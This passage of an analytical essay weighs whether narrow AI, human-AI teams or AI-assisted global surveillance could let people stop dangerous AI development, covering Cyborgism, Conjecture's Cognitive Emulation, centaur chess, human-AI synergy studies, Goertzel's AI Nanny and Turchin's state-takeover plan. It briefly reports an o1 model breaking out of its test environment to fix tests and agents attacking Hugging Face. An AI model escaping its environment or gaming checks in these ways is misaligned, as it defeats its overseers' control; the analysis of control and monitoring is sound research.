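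AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over several decades. Nobody has a similar archive of working molecular machines. Yudkowsky makes this objection in point 11, arguing that training a system through a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be far too expensive, so the system has to practise on something cheaper and then succeed at something very different. He says the same of burning GPUs, because somebody would notice before a team got a thousand tries.

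A project could reduce how much it has to do without testing it first. Engineers can simulate a molecular motor, build it in a sealed laboratory and discard it if it fails, as often as their resources allow. They can test the full machine the same way, which leaves only its release into the open world untested. Drexler's planned defences allow for this with wide safety margins, so they should work even if the simulations are somewhat wrong.

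Margins help when people know roughly what could go wrong and can add strength or resources. They help less when a machine meets something its designers left out altogether, such as the cold GPUs in the warehouse. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strong against acts that end in one irreversible release, but weaker against laboratory instruments, medical treatments that volunteers can try, and other products that can fail without ending the project.

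Yudkowsky also argues in point 11 that any system that succeeds at something unlike its training must be good at generalising, and he expects its alignment to be much harder to carry over than its abilities. But a system can generalise to new molecules because the same physics applies to all of them, and this doesn't require it to generalise to new ways of influencing people. If developers could get the first kind of generalisation without the second, they would have the limited system they want. AlphaFold is some evidence that they can, at least where the input and output are fixed and the data are plentiful.

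### Specialists and general models

According to *Engineering the future*, training AlphaFold took about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as training GPT-4, OpenAI's general language model of 2023. If a pivotal problem were as well suited to specialised training as protein folding, a small group could afford the computation needed to solve it without the resources of a leading AI company.

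Mathematics also looked suitable, because a computer can check whether a formal proof is correct. In 2024 DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They solved four of the six problems and scored one point too few for a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

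A year later, general language models from DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, reading the questions in ordinary English and finishing within the contestants' time limit. A specialised prover from the company Harmonic also solved five that year, so the specialists were still competitive, but the general models had caught up in one of the domains best suited to specialists. In 2026, Mint reported a machine-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by a mathematician using Claude, another general model.

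DeepMind's general model had received extra training on mathematics, so general training alone may not have been enough for its result. The result suggests that the strongest system for a hard task may be a general model with specialised training added. Aguirre expects something similar. In a footnote, he imagines developers with a fixed computing budget spending half of it on a general model and half on a narrower range of tasks. Such a system might be safe for other reasons, but not because it lacked knowledge of the world beyond those tasks.

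Self-driving cars show why specialized systems may need this breadth. Aguirre notes that small systems can drive fairly reliably, but that reaching the safety people demand takes extensive knowledge of the real world. A car has to handle whatever appears in the road, while a protein predictor only has to handle proteins. Designing a scanner is more like predicting proteins, but designing machines to hunt for chips around the world is much more like driving.

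Progress on a narrow system may also help the developers of general ones. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* points out that somebody could use the methods behind a pivotal AI that is "blind to the world" to train a general agent on real-world data. A team that relied on a new training method would have to keep it secret, or a rival might use it to build a dangerous system sooner.

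### The pressure to add agency

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs will lose to agent AIs even if both are possible. The economic part of the argument is that human oversight slows decisions. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program needs to make a decision, infinitely fast software could only double its speed. A competitor without the overseer would be far ahead. Gwern also describes how human players lost their role in "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. Grandmasters originally chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players picked from moves the program suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

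The rest of the argument is that agency makes a system more intelligent. Suppose a program has to find an unknown dividing point on a line to within a millionth of the line's length. It needs on the order of a million examples if they are chosen at random, but only about 20 if it chooses each one itself, because it can halve the remaining interval every time. AlphaGo shows the same advantage on a larger scale. It reached professional level by imitating human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool when acting doesn't help, so with enough training it should never do worse.

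Gwern makes a good argument that some agency helps, but the agency it requires can be very limited. A program that chooses which point on a line to examine needs no goals beyond that task, and AlphaGo chose only moves on a board. An AI that designs molecules could choose its own simulations in the same way. Gwern would expect further gains from letting it run experiments, find its own data on the internet and redesign itself, so a developer under competitive pressure would have reasons to loosen the limits one at a time.

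Drexler answers the economic argument by saying that speed matters mainly for tactical decisions, such as steering a missile. People have time to think about strategy, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for them to choose from. This seems right for a pivotal act. If a system finished a design in a day and people spent a hundred days checking it, the check would make the process about a hundred times slower. That delay would ruin a trading firm, but it would fit easily within a two-year lead over rivals, though it would take up more than half of a six-month lead.

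He also expects training to remove unwanted behaviour, because anything a system does apart from its task wastes computing power. But dangerous behaviour can serve the task. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Training for efficiency wouldn't necessarily remove this behaviour, since it helped the model do its task. The page also claims that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more agent-like, and that companies are deliberately building agents because their customers want them.

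Aguirre concedes much of this. He writes that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to raise the other two, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He would counter the commercial pressure with legal limits on computing power and strict liability for the most dangerous systems. Developers would then keep building tools because governments had made the alternatives expensive or illegal, so his proposal depends on the political agreement that Yudkowsky thinks is out of reach.

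Without such laws, competition will push companies away from keeping AI narrow. The leading companies already sell general-purpose agents, and a firm that refused to build them would lose customers to firms that did. But a pivotal act requires only that one group build one limited system and use it in time, even if the rest of the market builds general ones. A government or a charity could pay for that system even if it were unprofitable. AlphaFold suggests that such a system is technically possible where data are plentiful, the task is exactly specified and failures have minor consequences. A laboratory scanner might meet those conditions, but machines that hunt down chips across the world would not. Nobody has yet described a task that meets all three conditions and would also stop every other developer.

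## What human judgement adds to AI, and what it costs

If a narrow system can't carry out a pivotal act alone, people might supply what it lacks. In a human-AI team, people set goals, judge or choose, and AI systems do part of the thinking. Such a team might be able to do things that neither people nor a safe AI could do separately.

A team of people and AI can be compared with people working alone or with whichever member is stronger. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of research on chess, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) write P(H) for the performance of people alone, P(A) for the AI alone and P(H + A) for the team. Augmentation is the team's improvement over unaided people, P(H + A) − P(H). Synergy is its improvement over the stronger member, P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}. A beginner who copies a chess program's every move shows large augmentation but no synergy, because the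 team plays only as well as the program alone.

A pivotal weak act needs synergy between people and AI. If the AI alone would do as well as the team, it already has the abilities that Yudkowsky considers dangerous, and human involvement only makes it look like a tool.

### Steering a model that has no goals

Kees and janus (2023), in *Cyborgism*, propose working with language models trained only to predict the next piece of text. They call such a model a simulator because it continues any document in the same manner and has no aims of its own. It makes a poor research assistant because it drifts from its task, loses track of long texts, knows little about present circumstances and makes erratic mistakes. Companies try to train these faults out, but Kees and janus argue that the faults are what separate the model from a dangerous agent, and that removing each one brings the model closer to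 becoming one.

They would leave the model as it is and have a person supply the missing abilities. Their main example is Loom, a program that shows a model's text as a branching tree:

1. A researcher writes the start of a document, such as an essay on an unsolved problem.
2. The model produces several continuations.
3. The researcher cuts the branches that have gone wrong and picks a promising one.
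4. The model continues from there, and the researcher can return to any earlier point and branch again.

Some of the faults then become useful. An erratic model produces unusual ideas, and it doesn't matter if most are bad when a person keeps only the best. A model that has no memory outside its text can make a fresh start on a problem where people have become stuck.

A little human judgement can greatly affect what a model produces. For example, if a researcher picks one of four continuations at ten successive points, they have chosen one path out of 4<sup>10</sup>, about a million, after reading only 40 passages. But if all four continuations contain the same subtle error, choosing among them won't remove it. Kees and janus want only the person to steer, which requires someone who can tell where each branch is heading.

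The method's proponents admit that most of their evidence for it is anecdotal. They also worry that usefulness and agency are hard to separate, and compare the problem to aiming a missile. Engineers can improve the missile's shape and launcher, but wind limits its accuracy until they install a computer that steers it towards the target. Similarly, a record of the branches that researchers kept could train a program to choose branches for them. Developers of dangerous AI could also use the tools.

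The purpose of *Cyborgism* is to get as much alignment research as possible out of AI before a powerful agent takes control. It doesn't describe a pivotal act, and it mostly leaves aside ways of gaining time. It matters to Yudkowsky's argument because the thinking it describes might be powerful only while a person is directing it. That would be an exception to his fourth premise, that thinking powerful enough for a pivotal act is not passively safe.

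### Confining an AI to human reasoning

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, proposes systems that reach their answers by steps people can follow. Such a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture calls a computation "Magic" if it works without anyone knowing why. Developers would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it is.

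Developers would divide a job into simpler parts and build a component for each. Conjecture's website later described training models for specific, predictable tasks and using language models sparingly. Because the developers would understand the components, they could predict what the whole system can do, keep it near human ability and notice if it was about to exceed that level. Conjecture would consider the approach successful if these systems could replace the people in any arrangement without greatly changing how it works.

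Conjecture wants to build AI whose internal workings people can understand. Unlike whole brain emulation, the approach doesn't copy the brain's neurons. People might trust an uploaded mind because they trust the person it came from, even though nobody understands how it works internally.

The company hopes that these systems could speed up alignment research and other hard work enough to end the acute risk period before anyone deploys AGI. Since they would stay near the human level, they would mostly do more of the kind of thinking people can already do, or do it faster. The plan therefore assumes that Yudkowsky's third premise, that the AI must supply thinking that people lack, is false.

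Conjecture admits that its path is slower. It compares Deep Blue, which took a great deal of specialised human work, with AlphaZero, a later program that is simpler in some ways and plays far better chess. A developer that avoids methods it doesn't understand must give up the ones behind the strongest current systems, while its rivals keep using them.

Conjecture also withheld most technical details to avoid helping those rivals, which makes the plan hard for outsiders to assess. One reader commented under *Cognitive Emulation* on LessWrong that the work is so disconnected from other safety research that it will matter only if the company is extraordinarily successful. Another replied that it is good for a proposal to be very different when nobody knows how to solve the problem.

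### When chess players stopped helping

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he introduced advanced chess, in which players use a chess program during the game. He expected the program to calculate and the player to supply strategy. From 2005 to 2008, "freestyle" tournaments let people use computers without limit during games. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that these teams of people and computers outperformed both the best people and the best programs.

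The size of the human-computer teams' advantage is uncertain. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 team performances with 849 by computers alone from the same years, using Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013, to judge both. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's choice of move, but computers were slightly ahead when the ranking used average error. Many of the computers had more time per game, so the comparison may be unfair to the teams.

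*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives an example of what a person could add to chess engines. In correspondence chess, players have days to think about a move and may use computers. In one game, the engines of the time favoured a line that left Edwards a pawn ahead. He saw that his opponent could block the pawn and draw the endgame, which the engines couldn't look far enough ahead to find. He chose another move and won.

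This kind of help mattered less as the engines improved. Some commentators quoted in *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, thought that people no longer added anything in ninety-minute games but still did in games with a day for each move. The slow games later changed too. In the final of the 32nd world correspondence championship, which ran from 2020 to 2022, 119 of the 136 games were draws, according to a forum post, *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. One player lost 13 of the other 17, and without his games, 116 out of 120 were draws. Edwards took the title with two wins, one of which resulted from a clerical error.

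So many draws suggest that the engines left almost nothing for the players to improve, and don't show that the players were making the engines' play worse. For a time, people also chose between programs when their recommendations differed, but Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now does this too.

Ciancarini and Pareschi describe the human in this situation as an "asymmetric error channel". The better the machine's choice, the fewer chances a person has to improve it, while the chances to spoil it remain. They add that people can still contribute as machines improve, by moving to other parts of the work. Playing strength became a poorer guide to a team's results, and skill at selecting and tuning programs became more important.

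In simulation, Shoresh combined Leela, a strong chess engine that learned by playing itself, with Maia, a program that imitates human players. The result suggests that human-like play can still contribute something to a much stronger engine's play. But software combined the two, and a real player would have to recognise when to trust the engine and when to trust their own judgement.

The rules of chess also define what winning means, whereas the hardest part of a pivotal act is deciding what counts as success, which can depend on details such as whether a chip belongs to a rival's data centre or to a hospital. People may therefore stay useful for longer in work with unclear goals than they did in chess. However, teams of people and chess programs had an advantage only while the programs were good enough to help but still needed human input. A team planning a pivotal act would have to finish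 it during a similar period in its own field.

### What 106 experiments found

The broadest evidence outside chess comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

The differences here are in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, which is augmentation. They did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), so there was no synergy on average.

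The average hides a large split. Where people were better than the AI, the team beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

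Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own answer over the AI's. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they examined.

Overruling an AI usefully gets harder as the AI improves. When a question has only two possible answers, overruling the AI helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it. An AI that is right 73% of the time is wrong 27% of the time, so the person has to pick out cases where it errs about twice as often as usual. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the person has to find cases where it errs fifty times as often as usual.

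Average synergy was higher for open-ended tasks, such as writing a text or making an image (0.19), than for choosing from a fixed set of options (−0.27). The positive figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two figures is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work often combines an idea, which a person may be better at producing, with routine detail that an AI can fill in. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, as a project like the molecular designer would.

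These experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, so the averages are out of date. The pattern is more likely to last, which is discouraging because AI has since overtaken people at more tasks. But the analysis included only tasks that people and AI could each do alone. A pivotal act would not be such a task if people lacked the design skill it required and the AI lacked the knowledge of the world. The results therefore count against adding a human reviewer to an AI that is already better at the whole job, but they are weak evidence about teams whose members do different jobs.

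People can also learn from an AI and then decide without it. In a 2025 experiment that Ciancarini and Pareschi describe, Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were absent from human games and taught them to four elite grandmasters. The grandmasters then played better on test positions. The sample was small, but the result suggests that experts can learn some of what a superhuman system has learned, which would make them better judges of its work.

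### The limit on speed

Suppose people keep a share *h* of the work and AI does the rest *s* times as fast. A project that used to take one year now takes *h* years for the human part and (1 − *h*)/*s* years for the AI's part, so

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

This is the same formula as Amdahl's law in computer science, which gives the gain from running part of a program on many processors.

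| Share left to people (*h*) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Once the AI is fast, making it faster adds little to the gain. With *h* at 0.2, raising *s* from 100 to 1,000 increases the gain only from 4.8 to just under 5, whereas halving the human share with *s* still at 100 increases it to 9.2. A team in a hurry therefore has a strong reason to remove people, even though their judgement may be what makes the project safe.

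The hundred million hours of software checking imagined earlier would take a thousand specialists fifty years. To finish within a two-year lead over rivals, they would need to go 25 times as fast. With an AI that works a hundred times as fast as they do, they could keep only about 3% of the work for themselves. If they kept 20%, the project would take more than ten years.

The formula holds the number of people fixed, which can make the limit look too strict. Five thousand specialists could do that 20% in two years if the work divides neatly among them. That is true of checking separate programs, but probably not of deciding whether a single plan would end the acute risk period.

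It can also make the gain look too large, because AI creates new work. If people still do 20% of the original project and spend another 10% of its original length reviewing the AI's output, the speed-up falls from 4.8 to 3.2.

It doesn't apply at all when AI makes the result better without making it quicker, or makes possible something that people would never have finished. Kees and janus hope for this kind of gain. A person using Loom reads a great deal of text, so the human share stays large. Kees and janus accept that speeding up present research would have limited results, and they hope for kinds of thinking that people have not been able to do before.

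### When checking adds safety

People can add safety by checking an AI's work if judging an answer is easier than producing it. Finding a lock's combination may take thousands of attempts, but testing a suggested one takes a single attempt. With a machine-checked proof, a computer even does the checking. Checking is much harder in chess, where a player who could reliably judge a superhuman engine's move would nearly be able to find it.

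A reviewer can make a project safer even while lowering average performance. Suppose 1% of an AI's designs are deadly, and a reviewer rejects 60% of the deadly ones but also 20% of the good ones. The reviewer makes the right choice about 80% of the time, compared with 99% for building everything. But the share of built designs that are deadly falls from 1% to about 0.5%. Vaccaro and colleagues combined experiments that measured task performance, so their average might not show this kind of benefit.

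Halving the risk helps a lot with a product that people can withdraw, but it is much less reassuring for a machine that they can release only once. The reviewer in the example also has to recognise most of the deadly designs, which is difficult when the harm isn't visible. A treatment that raises intelligence within a month, for instance, may cause brain disease ten years later.

Yudkowsky objects to relying on such checks in his 2022 list. He argues that if a pivotal plan works because the AI knows something that people don't, people won't be able to foresee everything the plan will do. He concludes that no AI output is both pivotal and safe to use after a human check.

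This argument is persuasive for a complete plan to stop every rival, because the plan's effects depend on how thousands of people and machines respond. It is less persuasive for a component such as the brain scanner, which engineers can test on tissue whose structure they already know, without understanding how the AI arrived at the design. People still have to do the rest of the act.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither an AI's explanation nor its stated confidence made a significant difference to how well teams performed. Conjecture could reply that in those experiments the explanation accompanied a decision, whereas in its systems the readable steps would produce the decision. This matters because a fluent explanation may have little to do with how a model actually reached its answer. But readable steps protect people only if someone reads them, and the time spent reading adds to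 the human share of the work.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had identified an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company named it ART. The system centres on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene sits beside a repeating pattern of DNA, somewhat like the one in the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

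Anthropic's scientists had asked Claude to search a large database for interesting new examples of the enzyme. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent then noticed the pattern. Anthropic estimated that such an analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months, and said its own scientists had given "only high-level direction".

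Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years and had made the key finding more than a year before. The group hadn't published it, but its members had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre said they had shared important findings with it. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he was concerned that Anthropic might have used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

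NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work, but the result would look much the same if it had. If the company's account is right, two groups reached the same result independently, which would make the agents' finding more scientifically credible but less original. The agents may instead have followed work that people had already done, if Mestre's suspicion is right.

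Even without the Copenhagen group, the credit is hard to divide. Earlier researchers had discovered the enzyme itself, as Anthropic acknowledged, and others had collected the gene sequences. Anthropic's staff chose the question and did the laboratory experiments. The agents examined far more material than a person could read in a day, and one of them recognised something worth following up. Their search was fast, but in October researchers still hadn't established what ART does or shown that it can edit genes. That work was slower and still needed people and laboratories.

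How credit is divided between the scientists and the AI affects how much we can expect a limited AI to do. If choosing the question was the difficult step, people with a good search tool can achieve a lot. If the agents would have found the pattern after almost any instruction, the scientists' judgement added little, and the ability lay in a general model. Measuring this would require comparing people alone, the AI alone and the two together, as the chess and classification experiments did. Mestre's group can't represent people alone, because it had used Claude too. Outsiders also can't easily repeat Anthropic's search with less human direction, because the company didn't publish its exact prompts.

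## Global monitoring by narrow AI

A narrow AI that designs an instrument or finds an enzyme still leaves people to stop other developers themselves. Governments can already close a laboratory, but they often don't know which laboratories are dangerous, and they have no authority over those in other countries. In *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018), Alexey Turchin, who studies threats to human survival, describes how a state might use narrow AI to overcome both limits. His plan is probably the most explicit account of a pivotal act without general AI.

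### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Turchin adapted the idea from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) imagined an AI that would protect humanity for a limited time. It would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. Its goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its work, ending disease and scarcity, and avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand. It would resist changes to its own goals and rapid increases in its own intelligence. Within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary, it would hand control to a more intelligent AI, which people would by then have learned to build safely.

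Goertzel's argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can practically halt the advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, small groups can do more damage with fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor such groups.
4. A nanny is much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably turns out well.
5. Very long restrictions on new technology are undesirable.

The fifth, a value judgement, limits how long the nanny should stay in charge, although the abstract of Goertzel's later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also mentions a nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever.

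Critics have mostly attacked the fourth premise. Goertzel calls the nanny only mildly superhuman, but suggests it might be as far above people as people are above apes, which is close to what most writers mean by superintelligence. According to *Nanny AI*, a short LessWrong summary by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making the nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a superintelligence safe.

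Goertzel replies that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that an AI designed around fixed goals would have no reason to abandon them. He concedes that nobody could specify those goals perfectly. As a safeguard, he would make the nanny open to the suggestion that it has misunderstood them, but it could misunderstand that instruction too. He also imagines a critic asking what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the nanny took over, and answers only "Oops."

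### How a state might take control

Turchin agrees that a superintelligent nanny would recreate the problem it was meant to solve. He describes AI safety as a contradiction in which general AI must exist, because only powerful AI could police the whole world, but must not exist, because nobody can show it is safe. He tries to resolve the contradiction with narrow systems that get their power from a state's data and resources rather than general intelligence.

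His plan has four steps:

1. A state uses narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and knows that it has one.
2. It uses the advantage to take control of the world.
3. It sets up worldwide surveillance, which Turchin calls AI police, to find unauthorised AI projects and other sources of global catastrophe.
4. It bans advanced AI research, or lets it proceed slowly along some safe path.

Turchin expects the state to be a nuclear power and the work to begin in its intelligence service, which has plenty of money, secret data and skilled mathematicians. The service can also use all the research that outsiders publish while keeping its own secret, so he concludes that it would always be ahead of public knowledge. That was doubtful even in 2018. Intelligence agencies have led the world in code-breaking, but this is weak evidence that they lead in AI, and the strongest publicly known systems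 belong to private companies.

He thinks the state would have to combine several kinds of narrow AI. The kind he considers most promising gives the state what he calls informational dominance, the ability to learn its opponents' secrets while protecting its own. For example, the Allies built machines to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. They could also tell that they were ahead, because the Germans would have switched to harder codes if they had been able to break codes like Enigma themselves.

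Other advantages are harder to recognise. In 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that it knew how to make an atomic bomb, which left the United States unsure of the size of its own lead. A state could therefore have a decisive advantage and never use it. It could also wrongly believe it had one, and Turchin warns that acting on this belief might cause a world war.

The state would also have to act quickly, since Turchin expects any such advantage to last no more than about a year. In that time it would have to recognise its lead, force the other powers to submit and set up the surveillance. Informational dominance would help because the systems that provided it could later watch AI laboratories. A program that was only good at winning strategic contests would be useless for police work, so the state would have to invent the surveillance systems after its victory.

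Taking control of the world is also the part of the plan least suited to narrow AI. Turchin doubts that anyone could model world politics accurately enough to play it like a board game without general AI. To force another nuclear power to submit, a state must predict what frightened leaders will do, and a narrow system wouldn't know enough about people to predict this. The state's analysts could try, but they would face Yudkowsky's objection that people can't count on outmanoeuvring opponents as able as themselves.

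Turchin says he is working out what a hypothetical rational agent would do, not recommending the plan. It would mean starting a war against the whole world, and he sees "nothing good" in it. He also warns that the winner might become a corrupt or totalitarian world government, and that resistance to it might itself cause a catastrophe. A state that takes over the world is more likely to do so for nationalist reasons than to prevent superintelligence, so it may neglect AI safety once it has won. Turchin would prefer countries to set up a United Nations committee to prevent global risks, but he considers this unlikely without an obvious shared threat. He still concludes that narrow AI could be the only chance to stop a hostile superintelligence.

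Surveillance is possible without conquest. Governments could agree to monitoring by treaty, or many institutions could share the work in what Critch calls an "AI immune system". Turchin's peaceful committee would still need AI police.

### Watching for dangerous projects

Turchin would install monitoring tools in every research centre capable of building dangerous AI. The system would also look for people who might be doing such work elsewhere, much as some police forces have used software to identify likely offenders by their social connections. He says intelligence agencies already do all of this, but with blind spots.

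Narrow AI seems well suited to global monitoring. A program could compare chip sales, electricity use and network traffic, and list places to inspect. It would need no goals and no control over anything, because inspectors and courts would handle enforcement. It would mainly check more data than people have time to check, so Yudkowsky's premise that the AI must think of things people couldn't would not apply. People could also test the system before relying on it, which they can't do with an act like burning all GPUs. A government could hide harmless mock projects, see how many the program found and improve it. These tests might overstate how well the program would work, however, because real offenders would study it and adapt.

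Even an accurate detector can perform poorly if it has to watch too many people. Suppose ten dangerous projects exist, and the detector flags 99% of such projects but also 0.1% of everything harmless.

| What the system watches | Number watched | Dangerous projects flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer users | 1,000,000,000 | 9.9 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
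| Large computing sites | 5,000 | 9.9 | about 5 | about 2 in 3 |

Inspectors could visit all fifteen sites in a week. To raise only five false alarms among a billion users, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than one in 200 million.

A rich state might still try to watch individuals. If one check of the whole population produced a million false alarms, and each took eight hours to clear up, the work would occupy 4,000 investigators for a year. Checking everybody every month would require 48,000 investigators, who would spend nearly all their time investigating innocent people. By comparison, Turchin says the US National Security Agency employs roughly 40,000 people.

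A second independent test with the same accuracy would cut the false alarms from a million to a thousand. However, the system would then catch only about 98% of dangerous projects, because both tests would have to flag a project. The tests also may not be independent, since a film studio that uses a lot of computing power to render animations could look suspicious to both.

False alarms waste time, but a single missed project could be fatal. If there are ten projects and the detector has a 99% chance of noticing each one, the chance of catching them all is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.90. With a hundred projects, it falls to 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37, and getting it back to 0.90 would require 99.9% detection. These figures are correct only if the misses are independent. If one trick could hide many projects at once, a more accurate detector might not help much.

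The number of projects also depends on what a project needs. If dangerous AI requires a large computing site, few groups can attempt it, and inspectors know where to look. There are more projects to catch and more places to search if a home computer is enough. Even a detector that is 99% reliable at 5,000 known sites cannot find a project at a site inspectors don't know about.

Detection also has to be quick. OpenAI's own monitoring took days to raise an alarm about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and an outside inspector would usually know less than the developer about what was running on the machines.

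### Whether dangerous AI needs large sites

Developers train today's leading models on huge numbers of specialised chips, which are expensive and use a lot of electricity. According to *Please don't win the AI race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, this makes a ban on such training enforceable. The post predicts that enforcement will take years to set up, but Turchin's state would have only about a year.

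Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain might inform AI design, expects dangerous AI to need far less computing power. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC of that year could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. This assumes someone has discovered how to build such an AI and that people or the AI itself have spent a few years making it more efficient.

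Byrnes thinks that between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> signals pass through the brain's synapses (the connections between nerve cells) each second, and that a computer could reproduce the useful effect of each signal with about one arithmetic operation. That gives at most 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, roughly what the best gaming graphics card of 2023 could do. At the time, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for a human-level AI was 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>, 3,000 times as much. A project using 3,000 cards would need a small data centre, which inspectors might find. If Byrnes is right, it would need only one card, and stores had already sold about 130,000 of that model, apparently mostly to individuals.

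Byrnes thinks the true figure could be much lower still, because a program can use the brain's methods without imitating its cells. He later gave the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 video game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Imitating it perfectly required a modern PC running a thousand times as fast, but imperfect imitations had worked well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

The example shows that exact imitation can waste a lot of computing power, but not how much the brain's own methods need. Byrnes's figures are rough guesses about a method nobody has discovered. They also cover only running an AI, and training one may take far more computing power. He notes that estimates of how much more differ by a factor of about ten million, depending on whether they start from brains or from language models.

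Monitoring large sites would still be useful if developers had to train a dangerous system there before anyone could run it at home. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes discusses a more worrying scenario, once common in writing on AI risk, in which a small team with very little computing power goes from an unimpressive program to superintelligence within days, weeks or months. Inspectors who watched only large sites would miss such a team.

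The evidence from existing AI is less extreme, but it suggests a monitoring system would have to keep widening its search. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes Ngo citing an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms made AI 44 times as efficient over seven years. At that rate, the computation needed for a given result halves about every 15 months, so a project that once needed 10,000 chips would need about 230 of the same chips seven years later. For language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed halves about every eight months, which would reduce the project's requirement to 1,250 chips after two years.

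AI models are harder to control once their developers publish the weights, the numbers that define a model, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run them. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that these open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. It also found that a single gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best of six to twelve months earlier. Inspectors can't recall a model after thousands of people have copied it, so they would have to identify a dangerous one before its release.

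Developers can also divide a training run among many places. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter language model on machines spread over three continents. The following year, it further trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on computers offered by contributors around the world. Both models were much smaller than the leading ones, but if somebody could train a dangerous model this way, each location might be too small to attract attention.

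If inspectors responded by watching 500,000 sites instead of the original 5,000, they would get about 500 false alarms instead of five, which is still manageable. A government could therefore keep monitoring working for some years as algorithms improve, by lowering the size at which a site has to be inspected. Monitoring would fail once the required computer was so small that millions of people owned one. Large sites are a good point of control for today's most capable AI, but probably not a permanent one. Monitoring could still be pivotal if people used those years to solve alignment.

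### Whether stronger AI could defend the world

Even if small dangerous projects became impossible to find, governments and large companies might still defend people against them, because an AI that runs on a gaming PC would presumably be much weaker than one that fills a data centre. One could therefore argue that safety depends on whether the responsible developers stay ahead, and hardly at all on how much computing power a dangerous AI needs.

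Byrnes disagrees. He thinks large organisations might well not use powerful AI to protect the world from careless developers, even if they had it under firm control. They might fail to cooperate or simply not try, or attacking might be much easier than defending. He compares this to governments' failure to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Governments are powerful and employ many clever people, but most of those people don't work on the problem, and a few make it worse.

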